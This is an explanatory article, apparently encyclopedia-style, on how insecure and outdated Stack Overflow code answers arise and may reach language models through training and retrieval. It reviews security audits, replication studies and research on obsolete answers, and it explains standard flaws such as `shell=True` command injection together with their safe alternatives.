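# Outdated and insecure community answers as a source of language model behavior

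## How community answers work and how they reach a language model

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask questions about code and other programmers answer them. It opened in 2008 and belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on many subjects. Many answers contain short pieces of code that readers can copy into their own programs. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and AI coding assistants, learned to program partly from text like this, and some also search the web for it. Some of the code would leave a program open to attack, and some was written for software that has since changed. A model trained on this code may repeat its faults to people who never visit the site.

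Stack Overflow's collection is large and mostly old. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) reports about 24 million questions, 35.8 million answers and over 91 million comments. Few people add to it now. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 969 new questions for September 2026, against 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. The true fall is probably steeper, because the count leaves out deleted questions and older months have had more time to lose some. The company's senior vice president of community rejected predictions of the site's demise, arguing that the knowledge has not gone away and that people just get to it differently now (reported in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). The old answers can still matter as the site declines, and many people now reach them through a model.

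### What a page records

Suppose a programmer posts a question asking how to make a Python program run a system command, which is an instruction to the operating system that a person could also type into a terminal window. Over the following hours or years, other people post competing answers below the question. One real answer of this kind, number 61307412, involves a setting called `shell=True`. Another user commented below it, advising against the setting because "it opens the program to command injection vulnerabilities". *SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) uses this answer and its comment as its motivating example.

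Only the person who asked a question can mark an answer as accepted, and they can accept only one. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the mark shows only that the asker got an answer "that worked for them personally". Some askers never accept an answer, and those who do may leave the mark where it is when a better answer arrives. For code that runs a system command, "worked" means that the command ran when the asker tried it with harmless input, on one machine, on one day. That kind of test does not reveal a security fault. On most sites in the Stack Exchange network, the accepted answer moves to the top of the page, though Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for questions about itself, lists Stack Overflow as an exception.

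Other users vote on each answer, and its score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a score of 10 can mean ten upvotes and no downvotes, or sixty upvotes and fifty downvotes. Stack Overflow's *Why vote* describes an upvote as a signal that a post is useful and well researched, and a downvote as a signal that it is wrong, badly researched or unclear. In practice, votes also depend on earlier votes. *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* (Skeet, 2009), a post by one of the site's most prolific contributors, points out that an answer with a couple of early votes gets read more and so collects more votes. It also describes "sympathy" upvotes for answers whose scores had fallen below zero. Votes get no later review, so an upvote from 2011 still counts in full today, however much the software has changed since.

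Warnings about an answer usually go into the comments, which are an unreliable place for them. Meta Stack Exchange's *How do comments work?* sets out the rules. A comment can have at most 600 characters. On most sites, a user needs 50 points of reputation, earned through other people's votes, to comment on a stranger's answer, so a newcomer who spots a flaw may be unable to point it out there. A comment's author or a moderator can delete it without notice, and comments have no public revision history. The site treats comments as temporary notes that can be removed once the problem is fixed, but many stay up long afterwards. Readers may therefore see a warning about code that has already been fixed, or miss a warning that has been deleted.

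Users repair an answer by editing it. The new text replaces the old, which moves into the post's history, but the votes and the acceptance mark stay as they were. A high score may therefore come mostly from votes for code that is no longer on the page. Jallow and Bugiel trace one snippet that appeared in January 2013 with three weaknesses, all failures to release memory or close files after use. Nobody had edited it by December 2018, but by July 2020 someone had repaired two of the three. Researchers who looked at the answer in 2018 and in 2020 would have classified it differently, and both classifications would have been correct.

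The company periodically releases all of this as a data dump. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) lists its contents as posts, users, votes, comments, badges, edit history and links between posts, which come as separate tables. The table of posts holds only the most recent version of each post, according to the documentation of *The SOTorrent Dataset*, a research version of the dump by Baltes and colleagues. A snapshot is the state of the site at the date of one dump.

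### What `shell=True` lets an attacker do

Two lines of Python are enough to show the danger. They adapt an example from OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely*, a guide for developers of cloud software:

```python
address = "8.8.8.8; rm -rf /"
subprocess.call("ping -c 1 " + address, shell=True)
```

The first line is an example of what an attacker might type into a form that asks for a network address. The second line is the kind of snippet an answer might offer to run `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds. It joins the address to the command and passes the whole string to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another, so it runs `ping` and then `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on the machine. With an ordinary address, the snippet works as intended, so an asker would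 accept it.

The safe version passes the command as a list and leaves out `shell=True`. `ping` then receives everything the attacker typed as a single invalid address and stops with an error.

Command injection is listed as CWE-78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Its full name there is "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements Used in an OS Command". OpenSSF's *CWE-78*, a guide from an industry group for open-source security, recommends turning the shell off but adds that this does not stop every attack.

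Static analysers are programs that look for such faults in code without running it. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, identifies this one by the text `shell=True`. It then scans the command string and adjusts the severity it reports, according to OpenStack's *subprocess_popen_with_shell_equals_true*. The adjustment is needed because the setting is harmless if the programmer writes the whole command in advance, which leaves an attacker nowhere to insert anything. The Python documentation's *subprocess* page strongly discourages the setting where the command string includes input from outside. But a snippet on Stack Overflow is only a fragment of a program, and neither its author nor a static analyser can determine where the next user will get the address from. An insecure snippet is therefore one that would create a weakness if someone used it as written, and any count of insecure snippets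 depends partly on what the person counting assumes about the rest of the program.

### Insecure and obsolete are different faults

An obsolete answer is one whose advice no longer holds because software or good practice has changed. It need not be dangerous, and a dangerous answer need not be old. The `ping` example comes in four versions:

| | Current style | Older style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | `subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", address])` | `subprocess.call(["ping", "-c", "1", address])` |
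| Insecure | `subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + address, shell=True)` | `subprocess.call("ping -c 1 " + address, shell=True)` |

Python's maintainers added `run` in version 3.5, and the Python documentation now recommends it for every case it can handle. An answer that uses `call` with `shell=True` is therefore dated, and it is also insecure. Replacing `call` with `run` would update the answer but would not fix the security flaw, which comes from `shell=True`.

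The `call` function still works, so this is a mild form of obsolescence. Deprecated APIs are a more serious form. These are library functions (ready-made code that programs can call) that their maintainers advise against using and may remove. Code that depends on them may stop running after an upgrade.

The two faults also arise at different times. An answer goes out of date because of something that happens after it is written, whereas the `shell=True` snippet was open to attack from the start. The published advice changed later. In *subprocess.Popen documentation should contain a good warning*, a message on Python's bug tracker, Murray (2010) recorded in November 2010 that a warning about `shell=True` had been added to the documentation. Stack Overflow was about two years old by then, and anyone who recommended the setting in 2009 did so before that warning existed.

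An answer can become insecure with age, for instance when researchers break an encryption method it recommends. *Skill over Scale* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2023) notes that outdated code on the site can lead to vulnerabilities as well as compatibility problems. The distinction between outdated and insecure answers still matters, because a model could use a date as a clue that advice may be obsolete, but the date would not help it recognize an insecure snippet posted last week.

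### Training and retrieval

Community answers get into a model's replies in two ways. One is training, especially pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Pretraining optimizes only for prediction, so the model learns to reproduce patterns that are common in the collection, whether the code is safe or unsafe.

Model developers can get community answers by collecting the web pages themselves, using the data dump, or paying for access. Stack Overflow sells continuous access to its public dataset for training and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and names OpenAI and Google Cloud as partners. heise online reported in *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI and the rest of the world* that, since July 2024, people who download the dump from the company have had to state that they will not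 use it to train a large language model. Earlier dumps still circulate under an open licence, and volunteers publish an unofficial *Stack Exchange data dump* with content up to March 31, 2026.

How developers turn the tables into text determines what information is lost. A training document is usually one long string. In the dump, the words and code of an answer are in one column of the posts table. The creation date and score are in other columns, as the listing in MotherDuck's *StackOverflow Data* shows, and the comments are in a separate table. A developer who copies only the text column gets the `shell=True` code without its date, its score or the warning in the comments. The developer can lose the warning unintentionally by not joining the two tables.

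Some developers do keep answers and their comments together. For *Skill over Scale*, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn trained two small models, which label posts and do not write code, on a dump from March 2022. They kept answers that had at least one upvote and at least one comment, which left 15 million answers and 39.5 million comments, and placed each answer's comments directly after its text. The training input can therefore contain both the code and an objection to it. But they used votes only to select answers, and the input they describe has no score, acceptance mark or date. An earlier model, seBERT, was trained on data with all the code removed.

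A developer who kept every column would still be training on a snapshot of the posts. In 2018, the snippet that Jallow and Bugiel traced had three weaknesses, and its later repair would not have changed a model already trained on that version. If the developer also included the edit history, the model could learn what a correction looks like from the faulty and repaired versions side by side.

Community answers can also reach a model through retrieval, in which software finds documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. Retrieval can supply newer text than the training data, including comments and edits that people added after training ended. Whether the input includes them depends on what the search tool extracts. A whole page may include the date and the comments, while a short excerpt may contain little more than the code.

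Mukherjee and Hellendoorn argue in *SOSecure* that the search query normally comes from the user's request, which is unlikely to turn up discussions of security. For example, someone who does not know about command injection will ask how to run a command from a program without mentioning the risk. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn's system searches with the finished code instead, and in the `shell=True` case GPT-4 removed the flaw after receiving the answer and its comments.

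Retrieval is also changing with Stack Overflow for Agents, a newer service for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, these agents use short "Today I Learned" posts and blueprints more than questions and answers.

### Why the influence is hidden

Someone who finds answer 61307412 on the site can see the objection just below the code, but someone who asks a model may get similar code without the objection, because a model's reply normally names no source for what it learned in training. The open licence on Stack Overflow's content requires attribution, and the company says it demands attribution from its AI partners, but a trained model keeps no record of which answers influenced each line it writes. Retrieval is easier to trace because a tool can show links to the pages it used, though these help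 only users who open them.

Tracing a model's output back to its source is also unreliable. `shell=True` appears in tutorials, public code and manuals. OpenStack's security guide includes the unsafe `ping` function in full, under the heading "Incorrect". If a model writes that function, the pattern may have come from any or all of these sources.

It takes several separate findings to connect a bad answer on Stack Overflow with bad code from a model. The first is how many answers are insecure or obsolete, and the second is how many of those are in the text that models train on or retrieve. The third is whether they change what models write, which is not obvious because the same models have also trained on a great deal of good code. If they do, the fourth is whether a model given the date, score and comment can use them to discount the answer, as a careful programmer would.

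## Security audits of Stack Overflow answers

Published estimates of the share of insecure answers on Stack Overflow range from about 2% to 45%. Most of that gap comes from what the researchers counted. Some looked only at code that calls security functions, such as encryption, where there are many ways to make mistakes. Others looked at all the code in a programming language, most of which has little to do with security. The tools used to detect insecure code also differ, and in one case updating the detector changed the count more than new posts and edits did over three and a half years.

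### Java security code

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched all the Android posts in the site's March 2016 data dump for snippets that call Java's security libraries. They found 3,834 distinct snippets across questions and answers. Two reviewers checked the 1,360 answer snippets by hand against a list of known mistakes, such as broken ciphers and encryption keys written into the code, and labelled 420 (31%) insecure.

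The reviewers were cautious about labelling code insecure. They counted a snippet as secure if its safety depended on a value that the next programmer would supply. They also counted 342 snippets as secure that were unrelated to security, and leaving those out raises the insecure share to about 41%. They found faults in 277 of 431 snippets for encrypted connections, 159 of 189 snippets that encrypt data with a shared key, and none of the 279 snippets on digital signatures.

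For the snippets in questions, Fischer and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have already sorted how to sort new ones. It uses the words and symbols in a snippet and ignores what the code does. In the best of five test rounds, it flagged 72 snippets as insecure, of which 65 were, and missed 19 other insecure snippets. It classified 30% of the whole collection as insecure.

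In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) looked instead for security code that appears repeatedly on the site. They sorted 8,690 snippets into groups of near-copies and labelled every one by hand, using much the same list of mistakes. Of the 1,429 answers that contained security code, 644 (45%) were insecure. For encrypted connections, the figure was 355 of 505 (70%). Answers with duplicated code also got more views than the rest, so the 45% better represents the answers readers came across than the site as a whole.

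Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2017) read 503 posts on Java security for *Secure Coding Practices in Java*. Some concerned cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Java programmers can turn on a check that blocks such requests, but it sometimes blocks legitimate ones. According to *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019), which summarises the findings, every accepted answer about failures of this check recommended turning it off. Doing so removes the error, which gives askers a reason to accept the answer. Meng and colleagues warn that accepted answers on security "may be unsafe and outdated".

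### Copies in Android apps

Fischer and colleagues also searched for their snippets in 1,305,820 free Android apps. They reported that 15.4% of the apps contained a security-related snippet from Stack Overflow, and that 97.9% of those apps contained an insecure one.

One insecure snippet turned up in 180,388 apps, whereas all the others together turned up in 43,941, or 3.4% of the apps studied. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server sends a certificate to prove its identity, and a Java component called a TrustManager checks it. The snippet replaces this component with an empty one that accepts any certificate, so an attacker on the same network can pose as the server and read the traffic.

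The snippet came from a question, and askers often post code they are struggling with. Snippets from answers, secure or insecure, matched only 40,786 apps, or 3.1%.

It is also hard to be sure that the app developers copied this snippet from Stack Overflow. For most snippets, Fischer and colleagues compared the structure of the code, its fixed values and the security functions it calls. An empty method has no structure to compare, so for this snippet they matched the method names instead. Java requires those names in every TrustManager, so a match shows that an app has an empty TrustManager, but its developers could have taken it from a tutorial or written it themselves. Fischer and colleagues concede that they cannot prove where any copy came from. They think Stack Overflow is the likely source because developers rely on it heavily and the snippets with the most matches also had more views.

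Security warnings in the comments did not seem to stop people from copying insecure snippets. Insecure snippets with such warnings appeared in more apps than those without, and the empty TrustManager was one of the snippets with warnings. Popular snippets probably attract both more copying and more comments, so this does not mean that warnings encourage copying.

### Python, C and C++

*Snakes in Paradise?* (Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz, 2019) searched 44,966 Python answers for the names of functions that programmers are known to use unsafely. It found at least one in 7.1% of the answers, and in 9.8% of the 7,444 accepted ones. The most frequent problem was code injection, which lets an attacker run their own code through a program. All the answers were to questions linked from Python files on GitHub, so the sample leans towards answers that people used. A text search is easy to repeat exactly,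 but it does not show where a function's input comes from, for example in a call that uses `shell=True`.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, ran Cppcheck, a static analyser for C and C++, on 646,716 snippets from the December 2018 snapshot. The tool flagged weaknesses in 11,748 of them, or 1.8%. The researchers checked 100 of its flags by hand and agreed with 85.

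Most of these weaknesses are of a different kind from the Java ones. In the current versions of the answers, 54% of the weaknesses were cases of CWE-908, which includes using a variable before the program has given it a value. Zhang and colleagues looked up each type in a public database of vulnerabilities in real software and found no entries for this one, though the database may not cover it well. Errors in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory (CWE-119) had more than 12,000 entries but made up only 4% of the weaknesses on Stack Overflow. A typical weakness flagged in this audit is probably less serious than an app that accepts any certificate.

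In *Dicos*, Hong, Woo and Lee (2021) describe a tool, DICOS, that looks for insecure posts by comparing the first version of each post with the latest. It checks for changes in calls to security-sensitive functions, in security-related words, and in the order in which the code runs. If it finds at least two of these kinds of change, it flags the post as insecure, on the theory that security repairs produce them. DICOS therefore cannot assess posts that nobody has edited, and a post it flags may already show the repaired code. It flagged 12,458 of 668,520 edited posts on C, C++ and Android, or 1.9%. Hong and colleagues also found insecure snippets from these posts in the latest versions of 151 out of 2,000 popular open-source C or C++ projects.

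### Repeating the audits on newer snapshots

Jallow and Bugiel asked whether the results of six of these and similar studies would hold on newer data. For four, they report significantly different results. The results of the other two, the 2017 study by Fischer and colleagues and a follow-up to it, appeared stable, but Jallow and Bugiel could not rerun either study because the original classifiers were no longer available. Instead, they traced the snippets that Fischer and colleagues had already labelled. Of the 2,370 that they could find from the 2017 study, only nine had gone from insecure to secure by September 2023. Nobody has measured how secure the newer snippets are.

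One of the four changed results, for JavaScript, has little to do with security because most of the faults are stylistic, such as missing semicolons. The other three concern security, and for each, one can ask how much of the change comes from the site.

The share of accepted Python answers with an insecure snippet fell from 9.8% in Rahman and colleagues' study to 2.2% in Jallow and Bugiel's. The drop must come from edits to the answers, changes in the sample, or both. The detector cannot explain it, because Jallow and Bugiel used Rahman and colleagues' program and got the original numbers when they ran it on the original snapshot.

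The sample grew from 44,966 answers to 72,202, but the number of snippets fell from 529,054 to 239,575. The average fell from about twelve snippets per answer to about three, which ordinary editing is unlikely to explain. The counts of insecure code also moved in opposite directions. Snippets open to code injection rose from 2,319 to 5,734, while questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% of the total (nearly 2,000) to 4.9% (about 600). These changes seem more likely to come from a difference in how the two datasets select or store snippets than from a clean-up of Python answers, though the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

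**C and C++.** The number of snippets with weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254, but Jallow and Bugiel changed the method as well as the snapshot. They could not get the old version of the program that Zhang and colleagues had used to pick out C and C++ code, so they let Cppcheck reject whatever it could not read. They also used a newer Cppcheck. To their credit, they published the counts for both versions on both snapshots:

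| Snippets with weaknesses | December 2018 snapshot | June 2022 snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cppcheck 1.86 | 16,533 | 20,450 |
| Cppcheck 2.13 | 24,699 | 30,254 |

The total rise is 18,506. Of this, 4,785 appeared when they applied their version of the method to the old snapshot with the old Cppcheck. Switching to the newer Cppcheck then adds 8,166, and the newer snapshot adds another 5,555. In the reverse order, the snapshot adds 3,917 and Cppcheck adds 9,804. The newer snapshot therefore accounts for 21% to 30% of the rise, depending on the order.

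Even that part does not show that C and C++ answers got worse. The number of snippets long enough to analyse grew by 29.5% between the two snapshots, while the number with weaknesses grew by only 22% to 24% when measured with the same detector. The share with weaknesses therefore fell from 2.3% to 2.2% with the old Cppcheck and from 3.4% to 3.2% with the new one. Jallow and Bugiel conclude that the newer snapshot has "proportionally more vulnerable snippets", but this depends on changing the detector between snapshots. They preferred the new version because anyone doing the study later would have used it. That is a fair way to test whether a published result would replicate, but a poor way to measure how the site changed.

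The share of snippets with weaknesses may really have risen earlier. Zhang and colleagues used one detector throughout and found that it doubled between 2008 and 2018.

Both headline counts also include snippets that had a weakness only in an earlier version. Counting only current versions, Jallow and Bugiel report a fall from 7,481 answers to 5,721. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most snippets with weaknesses had never been edited.

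**DICOS.** The number of posts flagged as insecure rose from 12,458 to 30,359. But when Jallow and Bugiel ran the published program on the original snapshot, it flagged 26,550, so changes to the site don't explain 14,092 of the 17,901 additional posts, or nearly four-fifths. They found several bugs in the program, and Hong and colleagues did not reply to their questions about the difference.

### What low precision does to a headline

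Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. Hong and colleagues checked 1,388 flagged posts by hand and found 1,265 of them insecure, a precision of 91%. Jallow and Bugiel checked 1,788 flagged posts from the newer snapshot and found 194 insecure, a precision of 11%.

Multiplying each headline by its precision gives a rough number of correct flags:

- original: 12,458 × 0.91 ≈ 11,300
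- rerun: 30,359 × 0.11 ≈ 3,300

The headline more than doubled, yet the number of insecure posts behind it fell by about 70%.

The estimate is rough because the checked posts were not a random sample. Posts with all three kinds of change made up a much larger part of the checks than of the flags. It is possible to correct for this by treating them separately. In the rerun, 95 of the 788 checked posts with three kinds of change were insecure, as were 66 of 600 randomly chosen posts with two:

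4,887 × (95 ÷ 788) + 25,472 × (66 ÷ 600) ≈ 3,400

The same calculation gives about 10,200 for the original study, so the correction makes little difference to the comparison.

Jallow and Bugiel attribute the lower precision to changes in the code on Stack Overflow, but they measured precision only on the newer snapshot. The 26,550 flags on the old snapshot suggest that the program they ran does not behave like the one Hong and colleagues described. Jallow and Bugiel may also have judged posts more strictly than Hong and colleagues did. If precision on the old snapshot had also been 11%, its flags would have included about 2,900 insecure posts, and the number on the site would hardly have changed. The results therefore do not establish that two-thirds of the insecure posts had disappeared.

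Recall, the share of insecure posts that the detector catches, was higher, at 93% in the original and 87% in the rerun, but both figures cover only the posts that someone checked. In the rerun, Jallow and Bugiel checked 1,788 posts that DICOS had flagged and found 194 insecure ones. They checked only about 600 of the roughly one million unflagged posts and found 29 more, so DICOS had caught 194 out of 223, or 87%. If the insecure share of all unflagged posts were the same as in those 600, about 5%, DICOS would have missed about 50,000 insecure posts and caught 3,400. The 600 were mostly top-ranked posts and may not be typical, which makes 50,000 unreliable as an estimate, but 87% is still not a realistic recall for the whole site.

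### Acceptance, score and reputation

A reader without security training has to judge an answer by what the site shows: the acceptance mark, the score and the author's reputation. The audits allow a comparison of accepted answers with the rest:

| Share insecure | Accepted answers | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, Java security code | 45% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Python | 9.8% | 6.6% |
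| Hong and colleagues, C, C++ and Android | 1.67% | 1.99% |
| Jallow and Bugiel, DICOS rerun | 7.2% | 6.2% |

The 6.6% for Python is calculated from the totals that Rahman and colleagues published. For the DICOS rerun, Jallow and Bugiel reported 7.72% and 6.61%, but they divided the insecure posts by the secure ones, whereas Hong and colleagues divided by all posts. The table uses the same denominator for both. About nine in ten flags in the rerun were wrong, so the difference between the rerun's two columns means very little.

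Chen and colleagues' result is the most useful one here, because people labelled every snippet. They found that 239 of 536 accepted answers were insecure, almost exactly the same rate as among the other answers. In the Python data, accepted answers seem slightly less secure, possibly because they contain more code for a text search to match. Zhang and colleagues report that 73% of the weaknesses in C and C++ code were in answers that were not accepted. However, most answers are not accepted, and these made up 59% of the posts in Hong and colleagues' sample. Accepted answers in C and C++ may be a little safer than others, but the two samples are too different to say how much.

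An answer's score is also a poor guide to its security. In Chen and colleagues' sample, insecure answers had a mean score of 14 and secure ones a mean of 5, but the ranks of the scores did not differ significantly. If score and security were unrelated, a difference in ranks at least this large would occur 97% of the time (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers can raise the mean even when typical insecure answers score no higher than secure ones. Fischer and colleagues found average scores of 4.8 for secure answers and 4.4 for insecure ones. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the median score was zero or one regardless of how many weaknesses an answer had.

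The evidence on reputation is more mixed. Rahman and colleagues found no relation between a user's reputation and insecure Python code. Jallow and Bugiel also found none, although the p-value they print, 6.2, must be a mistake because p-values cannot exceed 1. For C and C++, Zhang and colleagues found that users who posted code without weaknesses had at least three times the median reputation of users who posted code with them. When Jallow and Bugiel reran that study, they found only an extremely small effect.

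Chen and colleagues also call reputation unreliable, but in their data, high-reputation users gave insecure answers less often. Stack Overflow gives "trusted user" status to people with at least 20,000 points of reputation, and 71 of the 208 answers by such users were insecure (34%). For everyone else, the figure works out to 573 of 1,221 (47%).

All three signals may fail for the same reason. The largest group of insecure near-copies that Chen and colleagues found contains 32 answers about encrypted connections, with code that accepts every certificate. This code makes the connection errors disappear, and the askers accepted 13 of the answers. Only one answer warned readers not to use the code in a real product. Authors can also earn their reputation in fields other than security. One user with 17,700 points and plenty of Android expertise had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without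 knowing they were insecure.

### What a static analyser can establish about a fragment

Static analysers are designed for whole programs and cannot parse many snippets. Cppcheck reported 154,198 problems in Zhang and colleagues' sample, of which 129,395 were syntax errors, usually because the snippet was incomplete. Zhang and colleagues excluded the snippets that produced these errors, so their audit does not show whether those snippets were secure.

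The share of snippets with weaknesses depends heavily on whether unreadable snippets are counted. When Jallow and Bugiel ran Cppcheck 1.86 on the 2018 snapshot, it could read only 170,974 of 724,784 snippets. It found weaknesses in 16,533, which is 2.3% of all the snippets but 9.7% of the readable ones. Cppcheck 2.13 could read 41% of the newer snapshot, up from 24%, which probably explains some of its additional flags.

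The JavaScript study reported that every one of 336,643 snippets broke at least one rule, but it counted snippets as faulty when the analyser could not parse them as JavaScript. Jallow and Bugiel found that 45.5% of the snippets had broken no rule and had only failed to parse.

To analyze incomplete snippets, Fischer and colleagues used a tool that guesses the types of undefined variables correctly about 91% of the time. They still could not process 15% of the answer snippets or a third of the question snippets.

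An analyser may be able to read a snippet but not tell whether it is safe, because safety can depend on how the code is used. AES in CBC mode, a common way of encrypting data, is open to a known attack when a client and a server exchange messages but not in other settings, so Fischer and colleagues listed it as both secure and insecure. MD5, an old function that turns data into a short fingerprint, is unsafe for passwords but harmless for sorting files. The programmer who copies the code decides how it is used. In a blog post about an audit of C++ answers, Stack Overflow (2019) said that its snippets "are not production-ready code" and that readers should understand and test them before use.

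An analyser can establish only that a fragment contains a pattern from a particular list. The absence of a flag is weak evidence of safety because no list is complete. Cppcheck, for example, covers 59 of the 89 types of weakness that the CWE catalogue gives for C and C++. A flag is stronger evidence of a real weakness for some patterns than for others. An uninitialised variable may only mean that the author left out a line to keep the answer short, but an empty TrustManager accepts a forged certificate in any program that relies on it. The 70% figure for Java answers on encrypted connections is therefore one of the most reliable in these audits, since many of the faults behind it are visible in the snippet itself.

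## How answers go out of date and how often they are corrected

An auditor can often find a security fault in the code itself. Obsolete answers are harder to find, because the code may be the same as on the day someone wrote it while the software around it has changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, relied on users' complaints instead. (Several of them also ran the C and C++ audit.)

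The study used answers from the August 2017 data dump that had a comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". It excluded an answer if the same word appeared in the question or in any answer to it, since the whole discussion might then be about old software. This left 52,177 answer threads, each made up of one answer and its comments. The site had about 23 million answers at the time, so the sample covered roughly one in 440.

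Zhang and colleagues checked by hand 669 threads that matched the keywords, and 167 of them, about a quarter, were false alarms. In one, the commenter meant only that a function's result would be "obsolete as soon as you got it". The researchers then drew more threads until they had confirmed 669 obsolete answers, which they used to study why answers go out of date and what people do about it.

Changes to third-party libraries or frameworks caused 32% of the confirmed cases, and changes to the programming language caused 31%. Another 16% had an outdated reference, such as a dead link, and 13% involved an outdated tool.

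Zhang and colleagues classed 63.8% of the answers as legacy advice, which people with older software can still use. For example, one commenter noted that an answer was obsolete as of version 3.0.0 of Rails, a framework for building websites. The answer was still correct for Rails 2. To use legacy advice safely, a reader needs to know its validity boundary, the date or software version at which it stops applying. Only 27.4% of the complaints mentioned a version number, and 7.6% mentioned a time.

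Web and mobile development had the highest rates. Users had complained about 0.36% of answers on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and 0.34% of those on Ajax, a technique for updating part of a web page. The rate was 0.32% for Android and for Objective-C, a language for Apple apps. The rates are low because they count only answers that drew a complaint. A topic could also rank high because its users complain more.

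### Answers that were obsolete from the start

In 58.4% of the threads, the complaint came within 24 hours of the answer. Software rarely changes that fast, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when posted. One answer recommended SoapFormatter, a component for saving data in C# programs. Three minutes later, another user commented that it was obsolete and suggested BinaryFormatter. Microsoft has since withdrawn BinaryFormatter for security reasons, so the correction is now out of date too.

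The 58.4% figure covers all 52,177 threads, including the false alarms. If a quarter of the threads were false alarms, the true share would be about 45% if all the comments in those threads came on the first day, and about 78% if none did.

The method also has a bigger problem, which is that it misses obsolete answers nobody complained about. A new answer gets attention from the asker, who is waiting for help, and from people writing competing answers. If the same answer goes out of date eight years later, the people who find it may just close the page. According to Stack Overflow, about a fifth of the upvotes on positively scored answers come on the first day, and most come after the answer is two years old. Readers keep arriving, but most complaints about obsolescence come at the start. Answers that aged slowly are therefore probably underrepresented, and the share of all obsolete answers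 that were already obsolete when posted could be well below 58.4%.

Even so, there are thousands of such answers. An answer posted in 2016 may describe the practice of 2012, so a recent date does not guarantee that the advice was current when it was posted.

### What happened after someone complained

All 669 answers confirmed as obsolete had drawn a complaint. Users then edited 20.5% of them to address the problem, and in 6.3% of cases someone posted a new, updated answer. When people reacted, they took 118 days on average. The correction rate for obsolete answers in general is probably lower, since this sample includes only answers that someone had complained about.

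Zhang and colleagues also counted edits of any kind across the full set of threads. Users had edited 30.7% of the accepted answers after a complaint, compared with 24.8% of the others. The researchers found no case where the asker had moved the acceptance mark to a different answer.

In 44.8% of cases, a commenter supplied an updated solution. A developer who collects only the text of the answers would miss these updates. The author of the obsolete answer pointed out the problem in 24.3% of cases, and someone new to the discussion did so in 38.2%.

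Answerers described their own habits more favourably. *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto, 2017) reports a survey sent to 607 high-reputation users, 201 of whom replied. A little over half had been told that code in their answers was outdated. Most of these said they frequently fixed such code, while about 19% said they rarely or never did. High-reputation users who answer a survey are probably more conscientious than the average answerer, and some may have overstated how often they fix code.

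The same researchers surveyed 89 visitors to the site, mostly through Facebook and a Thai technology forum. Two-thirds had run into problems with code they reused, and 56% never reported problems on the site. The sample is small and may not be typical, but the results support the suspicion that complaints reveal only some of the outdated answers.

### Counting without complaints

Zhang and colleagues also looked for outdated answers without relying on users to notice them. Internet protocols are defined in numbered documents called RFCs, and an official list shows which have been replaced. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, 10,793 (50%) mentioned a replaced one. Users had updated only 611 of these (5.7%). A new RFC may repeat most of the old one, so many of the other answers may still give sound advice. But the gap between this 50% and the less than 1% found by counting complaints shows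 how much a search for complaints can miss.

The researchers also tested all 5.5 million links in answers in September 2018 and found that 11.9% no longer worked.

Code that people copy to Stack Overflow from software projects can also become outdated, because the copy is usually not updated when the project changes. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that 66% of the Java snippets copied this way were outdated. The original may have changed to fix a bug or to add a feature, so an outdated copy is not necessarily faulty.

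### Security comments and security edits

Jallow and Bugiel used a classifier to find comments and edits that concerned security, in data up to June 2022. It marked 3,991,533 of 49 million comments (8.1%) as relevant to security. These comments were on 3,128,208 posts, of which 98,139 had also received a security-relevant edit:

98,139 ÷ 3,128,208 ≈ 3.1%

The true rate of repair is probably higher. The classifier sorts comments by their wording, so it produces false alarms, and the posts involved may need no repair. It also detects security edits only from the optional message explaining a change. Of 13.7 million edits to code, 9.4 million had no message. About 13% of the edits with a message concerned security. If the same share of edits without a message did too, there would be about three times as many security edits, and the repair rate might rise from 3.1% to around 10%. On the other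 hand, some of the 98,139 posts may have received an edit unrelated to the comment.

In the original audit of C and C++ snippets, 69% of those with weaknesses had never been revised. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the audit on the June 2022 snapshot, the figure was 80.6%. Once a snippet has been revised it stays revised, so the unrevised share of a fixed set cannot rise. The increase must come from snippets that were new to the count. Most of those were included because the method had changed, so the increase does not show that people had become less willing to edit.

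A revision may also leave the weakness in place. In the original audit, 30.1% of the weak snippets with one revision had fewer weaknesses afterwards, as did 41.8% of those with three or more. Only 31% of weak snippets had been revised, so roughly one in ten had improved. The repeat audit found much lower rates, 3.1% and 7.4%, which would put the improved share at about 1%. The two audits used different versions of the detector, so the true share may be anywhere between these estimates, but in both audits most weak snippets did not improve.

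### Copies that never receive the fix

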